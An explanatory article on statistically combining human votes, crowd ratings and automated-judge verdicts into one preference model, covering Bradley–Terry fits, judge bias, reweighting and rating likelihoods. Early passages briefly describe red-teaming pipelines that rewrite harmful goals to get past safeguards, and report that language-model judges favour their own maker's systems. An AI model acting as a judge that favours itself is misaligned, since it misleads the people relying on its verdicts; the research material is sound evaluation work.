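# Combining evaluation signals of differing reliability into one preference model

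## What is being combined, and why simple pooling fails

Most requests to a chat assistant have no answer key. To compare two answers or two systems, developers collect judgements from people and, increasingly, from software, and these judgements often disagree. Combining evaluation signals means fitting one statistical model, called a preference model, to all of the judgements. The model gives each output or system a score, and the scores are used to calculate the probability that people will prefer one to another. Developers use these models to rank systems and to train new ones.

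### Who judges, and in what form

An evaluation source is anything that judges outputs. Domain experts cost the most. Crowd workers, whom developers recruit through online platforms and pay by the task, cost less, and users judge for free. Arena, a company whose website has visitors vote on two anonymous answers to their prompt, reported in June 2026 that it had gathered more than 82 million votes. Automated judges are language models or classifiers that rate or compare outputs in place of a person. They are so cheap that their judgements can far outnumber those from people. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, paid about 157 dollars for some 60,000 verdicts from five commercial models.

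An automated red-teaming pipeline starts from a harmful goal, rewrites it into a prompt designed to get past a system's safeguards, and records whether the system complied. The usual summary is the attack success rate, the share of harmful goals for which a judge rules that the attack obtained the harmful behaviour. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that this judge may be a person, a language model or a function that searches the response for certain strings. A red-team result therefore already contains the errors of another evaluation source, often an automated one.

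The judgements come in several forms. In a comparison, the rater sees two outputs and picks one or declares a tie. In a rating, the rater grades one output alone, say from 0 to 10. Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2026) call these side-by-side and single-sided evaluation in *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals*. A pass-or-fail verdict is the coarsest kind of rating. In *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, experts and automated judges marked each criterion of a rubric as present or absent in a response. These forms carry different information. A tie can mean that both answers were good or that both were bad, as Arena notes of its own votes, and only a rating would distinguish the two cases. A model can use all these forms at once by assuming a latent score, an unobserved quality that every judgement reflects with some distortion. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Maia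 Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) assume that human judgements reflect the latent score, while the automated judge's reflect the same score plus features such as the length of the answer.

### The Bradley–Terry model

For comparisons the standard model is Bradley–Terry. It gives each system one number, s, and sets

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give σ(0) = 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95, so each further step adds less. Equivalently, the difference in scores is the logarithm of the odds that A wins.

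Suppose people compare two assistants, A and B, on 200 prompts and prefer A on 120 of them, or 60%. The odds are 120 to 80, or 1.5, so the model scores A higher than B by ln 1.5, about 0.41. Predictions depend only on the gap between scores, so a fit needs a convention to fix the scores themselves. *OSCAR* (2026), which ranks six systems from 1,689 human votes, makes the scores sum to zero and counts a tie as half a win. With two systems the model only restates the percentage, but with a third it can predict the result of a comparison nobody has made. If B beats a third assistant, C, in 70% of comparisons, the odds multiply (1.5 × 2.33 = 3.5), and A should beat C in about 78%. If people turn out to prefer C to A, giving each assistant a single score cannot fit all three results.

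Here the scores belong to whole systems, and Arena uses code of this kind for its public leaderboards. A reward model applies the same formula to individual responses. It is a neural network that reads a prompt and one response and returns a score, and developers use it to train other models or to select among them. In AutoEval, which Arena introduced on 30 July 2026, a reward model trained on millions of user votes scores two responses to the same prompt. A softmax, which for two options equals σ of the score difference, turns the scores into a fractional vote, and the ranking procedure combines these votes with human ones. For models released after the reward model's training data ended, Arena found a correlation above 0.98 between the automatic ranking and the live one. This is good evidence about how well the method ranks systems but much weaker evidence about how well it scores any single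 response, because mistakes on individual prompts can cancel over thousands of votes, whereas a developer who trains on the reward model's scores uses them one at a time.

### Three ways in which sources differ

Random error is the part of a judgement that would change on another occasion or with another rater from the same group. It is large even among specialists. Two experts in *PRBench* who marked the same responses reached a Cohen's κ of 0.589, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowd workers assessed 900 assistant responses, with about five assessments per response. An individual worker's scores agreed only weakly with the average of the other workers' scores (α = 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement). Random error is relatively harmless because averaging enough votes removes it. The standard error of a percentage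 p from n independent votes is √(p(1−p)/n), which for the 200 human comparisons of A and B is 3.5 percentage points, giving a 95% interval of 53% to 67%. Four times as many votes would halve the width of that interval.

Bias is systematic error, so collecting more judgements from the same source does not reduce it, and repeating the question does not expose it. Han and Kim gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite about 500 pairs of answers three times each, and its verdict on every pair was the same each time. Yet across the full study, the model gave systems from Google, its own maker, a win rate 15.5 points higher than human voters did. Self-preference of this sort is common. Arena reported in September 2026 that automated judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. The order of the answers also affects verdicts. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) swapped the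 two answers and counted changed verdicts. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, changed 32% of its verdicts, and the much stronger MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7%. Randomising the order stops this effect from favouring either system, but it does not restore the lost information. If a judge picks the first answer regardless of content in a fifth of cases, randomising the order still leaves every win rate a fifth of the way closer to 50%.

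People have biases as well. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports that users' evaluations of language models reflected their expectations more than the models' performance. Bias is always relative to a reference. Han and Kim note that a gap between a judge and Arena's voters does not show which side is right; the gap is a bias only if the aim is to predict those voters.

The difference between sources that is easiest to mistake for error is a difference in what they measure. Sources cover different prompts and represent different people, so two flawless sources can disagree because each measures something different. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examined 2,885 comparisons on which two experts agreed with each other and two crowd workers agreed with each other. The experts and the crowd chose opposite winners on 9.2% of them. With only two raters in each group, some of these reversals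 must be due to chance, but a reversal can also reflect different criteria, as when a crowd worker likes a friendly explanation and an expert spots the mistake in it. All three automated judges that Jha tested sided with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 points.

The ranking of the six systems in Jha's data was the same under both groups, but Jha calculates that the same shifts in win rate would move at least one system on a ten-system leaderboard with probability 0.86. As for prompts, an attack success rate depends on which harmful goals are in the test set, so Chouldechova and colleagues include the distribution of goals when they define what a red-team test measures. Collecting more votes or improving the judge will not turn a result about one set of prompts into a result about another.

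### Pooling the votes on A and B

In the same example, an automated judge compares A and B on 10,000 other prompts and picks A in 7,000 of them, or 70%. The aim is to learn how often people would prefer A. Both sets of prompts are drawn at random from the same collection, so coverage cannot explain the difference. Chance would produce a ten-point gap between samples of these sizes less than 1% of the time, so the judge is probably biased towards A.

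The simplest way to combine the two is to pool all the votes. That gives 7,120 wins for A in 10,200 comparisons, or 69.8%, with a 95% interval from 68.9% to 70.7%. The human votes barely affect this result because they make up only 2% of the total. A's estimated lead in latent score about doubles, from 0.41 to 0.84. The new interval looks seven or eight times as precise as the old one, but it lies wholly above the range that the human votes support.

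| Judge votes added to the 200 human votes | Pooled share for A | Apparent 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 53.2% to 66.8% |
| 1,000 | 68.3% | 65.7% to 71.0% |
| 10,000 | 69.8% | 68.9% to 70.7% |
| 100,000 | 70.0% | 69.7% to 70.3% |

Extra judge votes narrow the interval around 70%, the judge's own rate of picking A, but do not move it towards the human rate. Weighting each source by its statistical precision, a standard remedy when measurements differ in quality, fails for the same reason. The weights depend only on random error, and the judge's rate has so little that it receives 98% of the weight. If the human rate is 60%, the estimate from the judge's 10,000 votes is off by ten points, the typical error of a poll with 24 human votes.

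Where the 70% comes from is easier to see with two error rates. Call a comparison positive when people prefer A. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of those comparisons in which the judge also picks A. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of the comparisons that people give to B in which the judge picks A all the same. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the medical terms, sensitivity for the true positive rate and specificity for one minus the false positive rate. If people prefer A with probability π, the judge will pick A with probability

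TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π).

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) stresses that a raw judge win rate estimates this quantity, which in general is not π. If people prefer A 60% of the time, a judge with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.4 gives A a win rate of 0.54 + 0.16 = 70%. If people preferred A only 45% of the time, the same judge would give it 62.5%, and A's win rate would stay above 50% until human preference for A fell to 20%. The bias varies with the human preference rate, so subtracting a fixed ten points from every result would not correct it.

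The judge's error rates can't be worked out from its votes alone, either. A true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.55 would also turn a 60% human preference into 70%, and other pairs of rates would produce 70% from a different human preference. Telling these cases apart requires human and automated verdicts on the same items. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates both rates by counting in a small sample of this kind. Without such a sample, the usual confidence interval is misleading. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.3, and the nominal 95% interval around its raw score almost never contained the true value, except near the few values where the two kinds of error cancelled.

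Han and Kim found the same with real judges. They took 4,000 pairs of answers on which Arena users had voted, had five models judge them again, and measured how many verdicts each judge needed to reliably name the system that people preferred. On 23 pairs of systems with a clear human preference, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each needed only 25 verdicts for 22 of the pairs. GPT-6 Luna failed on 16 of the 23 even at the largest sample sizes tested, up to 100 verdicts a pair, and the larger Claude Opus 5.5 failed on eight. Some of those pairs may have been close enough for a bigger sample to settle, but where a judge favored the wrong system in the long run, more verdicts could only have made the wrong answer look more certain. Luna ran with its reasoning switched off, so its result may reflect that setting more than the model, but a user with no human votes to compare against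 could not have known that the judge was failing.

The first step is therefore to decide whose preferences the score should represent, and on which prompts. Comparisons, ratings and pass-or-fail verdicts then need a common scale, and each source needs a reliability estimate that includes how far its errors overlap with those of the others. Both are needed before a small sample of human judgements can be used to correct the cheap votes or help fit a richer model to them. Red-team results need separate corrections before they can be combined with the rest. A reward model is trained on the combined data only after these steps, and it still has to pass checks against new human judgements before anyone relies on it.

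## Deciding which prompts, which people and which qualities the score should represent

A win rate is an average over some set of prompts and some group of people, and it concerns a particular quality, such as overall preference or factual accuracy. If the developer does not choose these, they depend on whichever data happened to be cheap. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, write the target out as

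θ = E[F(μ(X))],

where X is a prompt from a stated distribution, μ(X) holds the probabilities that people prefer each system to each other system on that prompt, and F turns those probabilities into scores. The distribution of X, the people behind μ and the function F are all decisions, and different decisions can put different systems first.

### Which prompts

Suppose people prefer system A to system B on 80% of ordinary prompts but on only 30% of adversarial prompts, which are written to provoke a failure. A dataset with equal numbers of each gives A a win rate of 55%. If 99% of prompts in real use are ordinary and the rest are adversarial, A's win rate in use is 0.99 × 80% + 0.01 × 30% = 79.5%. A company choosing an assistant for its customers needs the 79.5% figure, while a team comparing how well the two systems withstand attacks needs the 30% figure.

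Reweighting converts the average over the data into an average over the target. Each judgement gets a weight equal to its category's share of the target divided by that category's share of the data, here 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 for ordinary prompts and 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 for adversarial ones. Post-stratification gives the same result by calculating a win rate within each category, or stratum, and averaging these rates with the target shares as weights.

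Both methods need overlap, meaning that the data must contain every kind of prompt that the target contains. Weighting cannot make up for an empty stratum, and a nearly empty one gives a very noisy estimate. Suppose that ten of 1,000 judgements from ordinary traffic concern adversarial prompts, and the target is half adversarial and half ordinary. After reweighting, each of the ten counts as much as 99 ordinary judgements, and the result is about as precise as 40 unweighted judgements would be. Finer strata make this worse. Multilevel regression and post-stratification, which *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) reviews, eases the problem by estimating each small stratum partly from the others before weighting the strata by their known population counts. It needs a regression model that is roughly right about how strata resemble one another.

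The less visible requirement is that judgements within a stratum carry over from the data to the target. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, state it as

P_source(Y | W) = P_target(Y | W),

where Y is the rating and W describes both the rater and the content. Their estimator combines weights with a model that predicts human ratings, and it remains valid if either of the two is good enough. It also allows for raters who skip some items, as crowd workers may do with disturbing content. But it still assumes the equation above, and so does every other method of this kind. Labelling a prompt "adversarial" satisfies the equation only if the adversarial prompts in the dataset resemble those that the system will meet.

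Public red-team benchmarks may not represent the prompts that real users send. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compared two of them, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The average text similarity was 0.18 among benchmark prompts and 0.057 between benchmark prompts and real queries. The benchmarks are therefore far from ordinary use, but they could still be close to real attacks, which nobody has published in large numbers.

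Prompts from actual traffic avoid much of the problem. In *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took conversations that users had held with an earlier model and had a new model write the next reply. Their summary reports results for GPT-5.4 on types of behaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 on release. The replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. A baseline of deliberately difficult prompts did so 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

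### Which people

Raters can be weighted in the same way. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to talk with two anonymous systems at once and compare them. Their model gives each of 28 systems a general score plus adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics, then averages the adjustments, weighted by census shares. Age mattered most, with a system's rank in one age group differing from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for politics and 1.3 for ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over, a difference that a leaderboard with mostly young voters would not have shown.

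The choice of traits to weight annotators by matters more than how the weights are calculated. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) advises weighting on characteristics that affect both who agrees to annotate and what they answer. Weighting by age to match the census doesn't correct for the possibility that a 60-year-old who does paid online surveys is more at ease with chatbots than most people of 60.

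Even a perfectly representative sample of people doesn't determine how to combine their preferences when they disagree. Suppose 60% of people slightly prefer answer X to answer Y, by 1 unit of utility, and 40% strongly prefer Y, by 4 units. If everyone votes for the answer they prefer, X wins with 60% of the vote. But the average utility of X minus that of Y is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 4 = −1, so Y is better by 1 unit per person on average.

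Real votes are noisier than this, and the noise partly reflects how strong people's preferences are. If each person votes according to the Bradley–Terry formula with these units, those who prefer X pick it only 73% of the time, while those who prefer Y pick it 98% of the time. X's share falls to 45%, so Y, which has the higher average utility, now wins the vote. This result depends partly on how people are split. With a 70–30 split and the same strengths, X would get 52% of the votes, although Y would still lead by half a unit on average.

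More votes of the same kind would not help. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that populations with different average utilities can produce identical win rates because the logistic function is curved. The 45% above could also have come from a population in which everyone prefers Y by only 0.22 units. For the same reason, the system with the higher average score across prompts may not have the higher average win rate.

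### What a standard fit does with disagreement

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which compromise a Bradley–Terry fit makes. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the model's input, such as who the rater was or which instructions the rater followed. They proved that the fit ranks alternatives by their Borda count, given unlimited data, pairs picked uniformly at random, and a model free to give every alternative any score. An alternative's Borda count, a measure from voting theory, is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another alternative from the set.

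At the best fit, each alternative's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its observed average win rate. Otherwise, a small change in its score would improve the fit. The predicted average rises with the score, so the alternative with the higher Borda count must have the higher score.

This means the fit can rank one answer above another that most people prefer. Suppose the example also has a third answer, Z, which everyone likes less than Y but which the 40% still prefer to X, and everyone again votes for the answer they prefer. X beats both Y and Z by 60 to 40, and Y beats Z every time. The Borda counts are 60% for X, 70% for Y and 20% for Z, so the fit puts Y first. Average utility also favours Y here, but only by coincidence. If the minority preferred Y to X by only half a unit, average utility would favour X, and the Borda counts would stay the same.

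Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the ranking matches average utility if people's utilities scatter around the average in the same way for every alternative, and independently from one alternative to the next. This is plausible when the scatter comes from careless errors, but much less so when the subject is divisive. In their example of failure, most users of a college-admissions chatbot are well off and prefer not to hear about a grant for poor students. Training on users' votes would teach the chatbot to leave out the information that matters most to a minority. They also prove that no method can always recover the average-utility ranking from comparisons of this kind, however many there are.

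Borda counts give less weight to extreme preferences, which can be good or bad depending on the goal. This hurts the students who need the grant, but it also limits the influence of a small group with very strong opinions. Average utility requires a unit that means the same for everyone, and nobody has a good way to check whether a unit does.

Later work has made this result narrower and, in practice, more worrying. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, the fit minimises its mismatch with the true preferences, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. If nearly all the comparisons were between X and Y, X would come first after all. How often each pair is compared therefore helps define the target, even if nobody intended it to. Halpern and colleagues add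 that near-copies of an existing answer can change the scores of the others. They also describe a proof that a model that scores answers by a weighted sum of fixed features can rank two answers in the opposite order to the one every rater prefers.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures this loss as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the trained model achieves. Halpern and colleagues report bounds on this ratio in terms of β, which measures how sharply votes respond to differences in utility. With one comparison per person, the worst-case ratio is at least about β/2 for every method when β is large. For the standard method, with no penalty for moving away from the original model, it is at least about β and at most of the order of β². Typical losses may be far smaller. The dependence on β makes sense, because the more reliably people vote for what they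 prefer, the less we can learn from their votes about how much they care.

### Getting more than a vote

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose is to learn a distribution of scores for each response in place of a single number. In the simpler version the model outputs a mean m and a standard deviation d, and the probability that a rater prefers a to b is

Φ((m_a − m_b) / √(d_a² + d_b²)),

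where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large d marks a response about which raters disagree for reasons missing from the input. They tried this on a dataset in which some raters had compared responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The share of variation that the visible text explained was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels alone and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels alone, but 0.53 for the mixture. So the method noticed that something was missing without knowing which label came from which instruction.

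The method is more useful as a warning than as a way to recover average utility. The impossibility result still holds, and the estimated spread is correct only if the assumed shape of the distribution is correct. With just two answers, a single win rate cannot determine two means and two spreads.

Another route is to ask the same person more than once. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, show that the number of repeats needed for each combination of user and task grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between two systems. One of their methods rests on a series for the log-odds of a win probability p:

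ln(p / (1 − p)) = (p − (1 − p)) + (p² − (1 − p)²)/2 + (p³ − (1 − p)³)/3 + …

With d votes from a person on the same pair, the estimator's expected value is the sum of the first d terms of this series. One vote gives only the first term, which is the win rate in another form. In the 70–30 example above, the expected value first puts Y ahead at five votes per person, and by a small margin.

Five votes is a lot to ask of each rater. Aiyer and Shao note that an early release of Arena's data held 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three each across all prompts. The theory also treats repeated votes as independent draws, but a person who sees the same two answers again will probably remember their first choice. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) avoids repeated votes by using the time each anonymous rater took to decide, assuming that strong preferences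 produce quick decisions. This needs only a timer, but long answers also take longer to read, and the model assumes that all raters need the same amount of evidence to decide.

### Error or a difference of values

The disagreement discussed so far comes from people who want different things, but some disagreement is just carelessness, and a merged model should average that away. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe an annotator who treats an item carefully with probability c and otherwise flips a coin. Comparing annotators with an expert doesn't work well as a check for carelessness, because an honest annotator may disagree with the expert. They suggest asking each annotator the same question twice and comparing the answers. Someone with a firm preference will give the same answer both times with probability (1 + c²)/2, which is 82% for an annotator who is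 careful four times in five and 50% for one who never is.

Consistent mistakes, such as always overlooking one kind of bug in a program, still need to be checked against the facts. It also helps to ask reviewers about each quality separately. In *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) had 28 creative professionals judge AI-made adverts, web pages and videos. The professionals agreed more on whether an output followed the prompt than on whether it looked good. One reviewer thought an image "editorial and stylish" and another thought it looked cheap. Neither is mistaken, and averaging their judgements produces a middling score that describes neither opinion.

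A forced choice can also make people appear to disagree when they don't. People who see no difference between two responses still have to pick one, and their picks look like those of an evenly divided population. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines when data can distinguish indifference from real disagreement. A tie option is the obvious precaution. In the survey by Petrova and colleagues, 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety ended in a tie, against 10% for the overall winner. Without that option, the public would have looked divided on safety.

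Where groups differ consistently on a matter of taste or values, it may be more accurate to use several scores, one for each group. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) treats the target as a list of group views, with no single correct label. A developer who has to ship one model still needs to combine these scores, but can then choose the weights openly.

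### When rater groups can share a scale

Comparing or averaging group scores makes sense only if a given score means the same thing in each group. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. They developed tests for it because an exam question can be harder for one group than for another of equal ability, for instance if it requires knowledge of a sport that only one group plays.

The groups need to judge some of the same items before their judgments can be compared. If experts judge only medical answers and crowd workers judge only poems, no analysis can tell a harsh group from a weak set of answers. When both groups vote on some of the same pairs, a simple check is to convert each group's votes on each pair to log-odds. If both groups respond to the same latent score and one is merely less sharp, its log-odds are a constant multiple of the other's. For example, if the crowd is half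 as sharp as the experts, a pair that the experts split 80–20 should split the crowd about 67–33. A crowd split of 35–65 on that pair would not fit this pattern.

The formal test is whether a model that gives each group its own score difference for the pair fits better than a model with one shared difference, by more than chance would explain. If the groups differ on only a few pairs, the analyst can give those pairs separate parameters and use the rest to keep both groups on a common scale. If they differ on most pairs, the groups are judging different qualities and should keep separate scores. In Jha's data, the experts and the crowd differed on some comparisons but not on the ranking, which suggests that a shared scale can work for whole systems even when it fails for individual responses.

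These tests cannot distinguish a group that rates more strictly from one that truly thinks worse of every answer. Either group could rate everything a point lower on a ten-point scale. The tests can also easily miss real differences when groups are small, so finding no difference is weak evidence that the groups share a common scale.

Researchers often assume invariance without testing it. For each quality, Petrova and colleagues' model has a single parameter, shared by all age groups, for how readily people declare a tie. The share of ties on the overall winner rose from 9.7% among the youngest group to 12.5% among the oldest. Under this model, the increase can only mean that older people see smaller differences between systems, but they may instead be more willing to declare a tie.

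### One score, or a score with a safety limit

Combining several qualities into one score raises the same problem as combining several people's preferences. The usual approach is to add the qualities up, with or without explicit weights, so that a large enough gain in helpfulness offsets any loss in safety. The alternative is to exclude systems that fail a separate safety requirement, then rank the rest by preference.

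There are serious arguments for using a single score. Refusing a harmless medical question does damage too, and a fixed limit on failures ignores how much usefulness is lost in meeting it. A limit can also separate systems that are nearly identical. If the maximum failure rate is 1%, a system at 1.1% is rejected and one at 0.9% is accepted, although no test of ordinary size can tell them apart. A single score makes explicit how much usefulness is traded for safety, so people can argue about it. Raters may also already take harm into account when they vote. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) builds on this idea by modelling each person's preference as private taste plus a safety penalty that everyone shares.

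The argument for a limit starts with the prompts, because an average over normal use barely reflects rare failures, however serious they are. In the example with 99% ordinary use, if A's win rate on adversarial prompts fell from 30% to zero, its overall win rate would fall only from 79.5% to 79.2%, and a rise from 80% to 80.3% on ordinary prompts would cancel the loss. The people who vote also don't necessarily bear the harm, since someone who asks for help with a fraud may be delighted with the answer. The 65% of ties on safety also supports a limit, because most ordinary conversations give raters nothing to judge safety by.

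A weighted sum may also misrepresent how people decide. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, cite an interview study on who should receive a donated kidney, in which half of the 20 participants used thresholds or other rules that a weighted sum cannot express. They prove that when overall judgements depend on several criteria in a complicated way, the best additive model can do as badly as guessing, up to a constant factor. Their own method assumes only that a better mark on one criterion never lowers the overall score, so it allows for thresholds.

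The case for a separate limit seems stronger for severe and rare harms, mainly because they barely change the average. For milder faults, such as a preachy tone, a trade-off is reasonable. A limit needs a set of harmful requests, a maximum failure rate and a required level of confidence. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 independent trials with no failures. An attack success rate can measure failures, but only for the goals and attacks it covers.

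It is better to collect judgements of each quality separately. A developer can later combine separate helpfulness and safety scores using any weights or limits, but can't recover those scores from a rater's single overall verdict.

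## Linking comparisons, ratings and pass/fail verdicts to one shared score

Even when every source judges the same quality, the judgements come in different units. One group of raters may prefer system A to system B in 60% of comparisons, while another gives A an average of 3.3 out of 5 and an automated checker passes 90% of A's answers. Pearce and Erosheva (2023) argue in *Modeling Preferences* that converting everything into one form can distort or discard data. For instance, treating the response with the higher rating as the winner of a comparison turns ratings of 5 and 4 into the same win as ratings of 5 and 1. It also turns two responses that both got a 4 into a tie, even if every rater would have picked the same one.

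The alternative is to keep each judgement as it is and model how it arises from the latent score. Each source needs a likelihood, which is a formula for the probability of each judgement it could make, given the scores. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the collected judgements most probable. Video-quality researchers already do this. *LEHA-CVQAD* (2025), for example, fits viewers' ratings and their choices between pairs of videos to one quality scale.

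### A likelihood for each kind of judgement

For comparisons, the likelihood is the Bradley–Terry formula. For ratings, a standard choice is the ordered logit. It assumes that a rater perceives the score s plus some random noise and reports which of several intervals the result falls into. Cutoffs c₁, c₂ and so on separate the intervals. If the noise follows the logistic distribution, then

P(rating = k) = σ(c_k − s) − σ(c_{k−1} − s),

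where the cutoff below the lowest rating is −∞ and the one above the highest is +∞. The first term is the probability of a rating of k or lower, and the second is the probability of a rating of k − 1 or lower. The fit estimates the cutoffs along with the scores, separately for each source. They need not be evenly spaced, so the model doesn't assume that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5, as an average rating does.

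A pass-or-fail verdict is a rating with a single cutoff t, so P(pass) = σ(s − t). This applies to one verdict on one response. Repeated attack attempts need a different formula, which belongs with the red-team results.

Suppose a source has cutoffs at −2, −1, 1 and 2, and a response scores 0.5. The probability that the source rates it 3 is σ(0.5) − σ(−1.5) = 0.62 − 0.18 = 0.44. The probabilities of ratings 1 to 5 are 0.08, 0.11, 0.44, 0.20 and 0.18, and the average rating is 3.3. The response loses a comparison with one that scores 1.5 with probability σ(1) = 0.73. A stricter source whose cutoffs are all one unit higher would give it an average rating of 2.7. If the two sources rated different responses, anyone comparing the plain averages would mistake that strictness for a difference in quality.

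Cutoffs can also handle ties. Placing cutoffs at −0.5 and 0.5 on the difference between two scores creates a middle interval for "no preference", so two equally good responses tie 24% of the time.

### Adding up the evidence

If the errors in different judgements are independent, the probability of all the judgements together is the product of their separate probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

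log L = Σ ln P(comparison | scores) + Σ ln P(rating | scores, cutoffs) + Σ ln P(verdict | scores, cutoff).

The formulas determine how far each judgement moves the scores, so nobody has to decide how many ratings a comparison is worth. Suppose a response has one rating, a 3 from the source above. Its most likely score is 0, the middle of the interval for a 3. If it then loses a comparison with a response known to score 1.5, its most likely score drops to −0.35. If it instead loses to one known to score −1.5, its most likely score drops to −1.4, because that loss is much more surprising.

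Fisher information measures how much information a judgement provides about a response's score on average, and its inverse is roughly the variance of the estimated score. For the response that scores 0.5, the five-point rating provides 0.30 units. A pass-or-fail test with a cutoff of 1, which the response passes 38% of the time, provides 0.24. A much easier test with a cutoff of −5 provides only 0.004, so one verdict from the harder test provides as much information as nearly 60 from the easier one. Adding more points to the rating scale would help little, since even an infinitely fine scale with the same noise could provide only 0.33 units.

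Some joint models still weight the two kinds of judgement. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, raise the likelihood of the comparisons to the power ω and the likelihood of the ratings to the power 1 − ω. They set ω to 0.5 and warn that it must be chosen carefully. Setting ω to 0.5 halves both log-likelihoods, so the best-fitting scores are the same as with an unweighted sum, except that the model's penalty on large values counts for twice as much. Any other ω gives one kind of judgement less weight than the other. Giving a source less weight can be a reasonable precaution when its likelihood is known to be wrong, but correcting the likelihood is better where possible.

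### What the sum assumes

The sum is valid only if all the sources depend on the same latent score. If the comparisons reflect accuracy and the ratings reflect tone, the fitted score blends the two in proportions that depend on how much data there is of each kind. Low-rank models, covered later, replace the single score with several.

The link functions, which turn scores into probabilities of judgements, also have to be right. A judge that favours its own maker's systems doesn't follow the plain Bradley–Terry formula, but adding a term for the favouritism can correct the formula. Katoch and colleagues added such a term for GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions for chat assistants, and estimated the advantage of systems from GPT-4's own family at 0.41. That is enough for such a system to win 60% of comparisons with an equally good rival, though they give no margin of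 error.

An error in the assumed noise is harder to see. Suppose the model multiplies the score difference by a number β, where a high β describes a rater who seldom errs. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, simulated people giving feedback to a robot and found that overestimating β did more damage than underestimating it. If A's true score is 1 higher than B's and a rater picks B by mistake, that choice has a probability of 0.27 under the true scores with β = 1, but only 0.007 with β = 5. Fitting the model with too high a β therefore distorts the scores to make the mistake more probable.

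Ghosal and colleagues advise measuring β for each kind of feedback on a small calibration set where the right answers are known, and otherwise guessing low. In a merged model, a low guess also causes errors. With β = 0.5, a win rate of 73% implies a gap of 2 where the true gap is 1, which will conflict with the ratings. The next section explains how to estimate β, the source's discrimination, from the data.

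Conditional independence is the assumption that most often fails with automated judges. When Han and Kim had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judge each pair three times, it gave the same verdict every time. Adding up those verdicts as if they were independent would triple the judge's influence without adding any information. Repeated verdicts are easy to drop, but mistakes that two different judges share are harder to find.

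### What fixes the scale

Comparisons depend only on the gap between two scores, so they can't show whether the winner was any good. The higher-scoring response wins 73% of the time whether the two score 3 and 2 or −2 and −3. Ratings can distinguish these pairs. With the cutoffs used above, a response scoring 3 is rated 5 with probability 0.73, and a response scoring −3 is rated 1 with the same probability.

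However, ratings determine the level of the scores only relative to the cutoffs. Adding 10 to every score and cutoff changes no prediction, so the analyst still has to fix one number, for instance by setting one source's passing cutoff to zero. A positive score then means this source would probably pass the response.

Pearce and Erosheva's model does not need even this convention. Each item has a quality p between 0 and 1, with 0 the best. A rating from 0 to M follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in M coin flips that each land heads with probability p. A beats B with probability σ(θ(p_B − p_A)). The ratings determine the qualities, and the comparisons then determine θ, which measures how sharply choices respond to differences in quality. Pearce and Erosheva prove that the two kinds of data together determine every parameter. However, the model has no cutoffs to estimate,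 and harsh and lenient judges have to share the same scale.

Comparisons also have to link all the systems, either directly or through other systems. If the systems split into two groups with no comparisons between them, all the scores in one group can rise by the same amount without affecting the fit, so the data cannot rank a system in one group against a system in the other. Ratings can link the groups if one source rated systems in both using the same set of cutoffs.

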